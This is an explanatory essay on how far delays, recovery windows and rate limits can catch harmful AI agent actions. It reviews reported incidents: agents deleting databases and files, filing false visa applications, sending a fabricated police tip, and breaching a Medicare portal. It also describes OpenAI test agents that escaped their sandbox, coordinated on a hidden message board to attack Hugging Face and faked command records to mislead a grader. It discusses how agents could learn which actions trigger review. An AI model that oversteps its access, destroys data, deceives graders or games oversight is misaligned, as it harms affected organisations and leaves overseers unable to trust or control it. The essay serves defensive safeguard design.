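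The wait also has to apply to any change that has the same effect as shortening the delay, such as moving files to a folder with no recovery window or giving control to a new group of administrators. If TRM Labs and Range are right, Drift lost its timelock through such a change.

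## Which agent failures a delay can catch and which it cannot

Even a delay that nobody has switched off can be useless against a particular failure. It prevents harm only if it meets three conditions:

1. The harm is still preventable during the delay.
2. A person or a program flags the action in that time.
3. The action passes through the delayed route.

The earlier estimate that a countdown might stop about 10% of dangerous actions assumed that all of them met the third condition. If half bypassed the countdown, it would stop only 5%. Deletions often meet all three conditions, but leaks, believable mistakes and break-ins each tend to fail at least one.

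### One destructive act that people notice

Delays work best against failures that people usually notice while the service can still restore the data, such as deleting a database. The founder of PocketOS raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a delay slightly longer than that would have been enough if he could have cancelled the deletion himself.

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Fortune (2025) reported that the system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which should have prevented any changes to live systems. The agent could still run the commands, so the freeze was apparently only an instruction.

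In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had vanished. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted them. According to Aftonbladet's account, as relayed in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the raw footage survived but several hundred days of work were lost.

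TV4 disputes that AI was responsible. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster at first said it knew nothing about an agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no independently acting AI agent was involved and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interpreted this as not ruling out some role for AI. After an investigation, TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that TV4 has kept the details private. "The human factor" could therefore mean that somebody deleted the files by hand or gave a program too much access.

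A recovery window would have worked in either case. The required length is unknown because neither company has said when the files disappeared or when the staff noticed.

### A fast run of small errors

An agent can finish a long run of small mistakes before its owner reads the first alert. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. An owner who needed five minutes to respond would have done so more than three minutes after the last file was deleted.

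The token bucket from the earlier example, which holds 10 tokens and refills at 6 a minute, would have limited the agent to about 20 deletions in those 103 seconds and 40 by the time the owner stopped it. But it would also make an agent take five and a half days to delete 48,000 temporary files. A recovery window would protect the files without slowing the agent.

A run can also be too short for a general limit to matter. According to The Insider, Anthropic has disclosed that its agents submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications through a US State Department website. The same bucket would have let all 20 through in under two minutes. A separate limit of one application per run would have prevented 19 of them, but someone would have had to anticipate visa applications or set a low limit for every outside website.

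### Disclosure of data

A recovery window does not help with leaks, because the recipient keeps a copy. A rate limit can reduce how much data leaves, but only a delay before it leaves can prevent the leak altogether.

Passwords and access keys are a partial exception, because a company can cancel a stolen one and make the thief's copy useless. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials after the break-in described below, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A fast response after a key leaks therefore limits the damage, but it can't recover files the thief has already copied with the key.

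An owner who gets an hour's notice that her agent will upload a file called "report.zip" might still not know what the file contains. Software could open the file and compare it with a list of customer names in seconds, so a one-minute hold with that check might stop more leaks than an hour-long hold without it.

### Plausible but wrong work

Suppose an agent prepares a quote for a customer and converts a supplier's prices from euros to dollars at last year's exchange rate. A manager will probably approve the quote whether they have ten minutes or a day to review it, because every figure looks normal and nothing on the page shows which rate the agent used. The company discovers the mistake months later, when it works out why the job lost money.

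A delay helps with this kind of error only if new information arrives during it. If a bookkeeper needs the monthly bank statement to check how an agent matched payments to invoices, a one-day hold on the agent's entries doesn't help. The hold should last until the statement arrives, however quickly the bookkeeper can respond.

A reviewer can easily catch some false work without checking the facts. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that in July 2026, during test tasks, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent fabricated information about an unsolved murder to a US police website. The destination should have been enough to alert a reviewer, because a test should not send tips to the police, even though the reviewer could not have told from the text which details were false. Once the message arrived, the police had only the text to judge it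 by.

### Actions outside the permitted systems

A company might hold every message from an agent's email tool for ten minutes but also give the agent a tool for running code. If that code can connect to a mail server, the agent can send messages that bypass the hold. No timer starts and the owner gets no notice, so a longer hold would not catch these messages either.

OpenAI's agents left their permitted systems in this way in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

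Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It wrote that it had detected the break-in "earlier this week", which would normally mean 13 July or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The exact detection date is therefore uncertain, because if the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it around 11 July.

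In the other incident, an OpenAI agent was on a permitted task, researching public spending on medicine, when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates this to between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

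OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI reviewed past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed hidden for longer. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the late notice, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that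 an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

The Hugging Face attack fails the third condition, because the agents used a route that OpenAI had not meant to give them. The Medicare breach more clearly fails the second condition. That agent was allowed to use the web, so a hold on all its web requests might have covered the harmful ones. But nobody flagged them for weeks, and a 54-day hold on each web page would have made research impossible.

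A delay applied by the service itself, like Railway's, would cover every route. But a statistics portal that held every request for a day would be of little use to researchers.

### How much time there was in real cases

For the break-ins, the last column shows what it would have taken for the delay to last until OpenAI noticed.

| Case | Action to harm | Action to discovery | Shortest delay that could have helped |
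|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | 30 days until trashed mail is gone for good | Unknown, probably minutes | A few minutes; Gmail already allowed 30 days |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | About 10 minutes, if the customer could cancel the deletion |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Seconds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Code file deletion | 103 seconds for the whole run | Unknown | Unknown |
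| *The Challenge Sverige*, reported October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; AI's role is disputed |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unknown | Up to 54 days for OpenAI; 84 days for the agency | Up to 54 days, on every web request |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 3 days from first internet access | 5 days at most for Hugging Face; 8 to 9 days for OpenAI | None on permitted tools; about 8 days if it covered every route |

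The eight-day figure for Hugging Face is rough because the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. If a delay had held back their other actions, the alert might have come on a different day.

With so many unknowns, the table can't show how common each kind of failure is or what length of delay would have helped most often. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigations of such incidents. Narrower initial inquiries could provide basic facts sooner, starting with when the agent acted, when the harm occurred and when someone discovered it.

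### Hundreds of agents acting together

A cap on each agent would have done little to stop the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had intended every agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

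Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack consisted of 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents. An agent limited by the bucket from the earlier example could take 25 actions in two and a half minutes. The average is rough, since some agents did far more than others and some may have helped only through the message board.

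The agents could also pass work to one another. METR found that one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and that the agents receiving them often handed parts to others. An agent that ran out of tokens could have handed off its work in the same way.

A single bucket for the whole group might not have stopped them either. Their 17,600 actions over the five days averaged about 2.4 a minute, well below a refill rate of 6. A shared limit would have slowed the busiest hours, but one low enough to make a difference would also have had to leave room for legitimate work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and nobody knew in advance which 700 to group together.

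A rate limit could even have hidden a warning sign. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal OpenAI service until it failed, and the resulting alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it. A rate limit might have kept the service running and given staff less reason to look. A rate limit should therefore alert someone when agents reach it.

### Harm spread over many steps

Suppose an agent leaks a list of 500 clients by mentioning one name in each of 500 routine emails to the same recipient. A reviewer who checks the emails one at a time will approve them all, even if she has ten days for each. Software that counted the client names sent to that recipient could stop the leak after five or ten names. The delay helps only by holding the next email while the software counts.

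The Hugging Face attack was partly like this. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini, but together they opened a way in. A Hugging Face employee said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud service was only a simulation, so a delay on such commands would have caught nothing. At eight seconds per action, the average in Yan's study of approval prompts, one person would need about 39 hours to review the whole attack. Hugging Face detected the attack when software connected several separate warning signs.

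Some agents may also behave well only when someone is watching. A delay can make this easier, because an agent can learn which of its actions trigger a notice. If it behaves well on those and does harm through the others, its owner will see a long series of harmless notices and may come to trust it more.

The agents in the July attack tried to mislead an automated grader that they expected to read the records of their work. METR says this expectation was mistaken. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. METR saw this only on a small scale, but a reviewer who relied on such a record during a delay could approve an action that never took place without noticing what the agent actually did. A notice based on the stored action would avoid this.

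### What slowing the agents could still achieve

Even when a human reviewer would see nothing wrong, a delay limits how much an agent can do before something else exposes it. This matters most for attacks that rely on trial and error, because a rate limit makes every failed attempt use up time. Hugging Face's report, as Forlini quotes it, lists how many paths an agent can test and how quickly it can replace failed ones among the main changes that agents bring.

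If a limit had held the whole group to one action a minute from 9 July, the 17,600 actions would have taken just over 12 days, until 21 July, and OpenAI would have found the agents before they finished. But the agents might have chosen their attempts more carefully and needed fewer.

A delay also leaves time for automated checks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that work at the agents' speed. Its extracts from the agents' reasoning suggest there was plenty for such a check to detect. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but resumed after a third agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A program reading those messages could have raised an alarm within the six minutes.

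OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The tests ran without those safeguards, so this is OpenAI's hindsight judgement of its own safeguards. A check on an agent's written reasoning would also miss any intentions the agent never wrote down.

OpenAI had more than six weeks to act before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the July outage, the company took the affected service offline and paused its cybersecurity tests, then resumed them on 7 July with some weaknesses fixed. The people in charge of the response had not understood how important the message board was, and on 8 July the agents built a new one and got back onto the internet. A longer pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to connect the outage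 with what the other team had seen in May.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place over a weekend, which suggests that its earlier alerts may have been slower on weekends. If a check takes a minute and a responder needs ten more, a 15-minute delay would leave time for both, provided the agents can't change it. By 26 June some of OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over the internal service they later overloaded, so they could probably have removed any limit OpenAI had set there.
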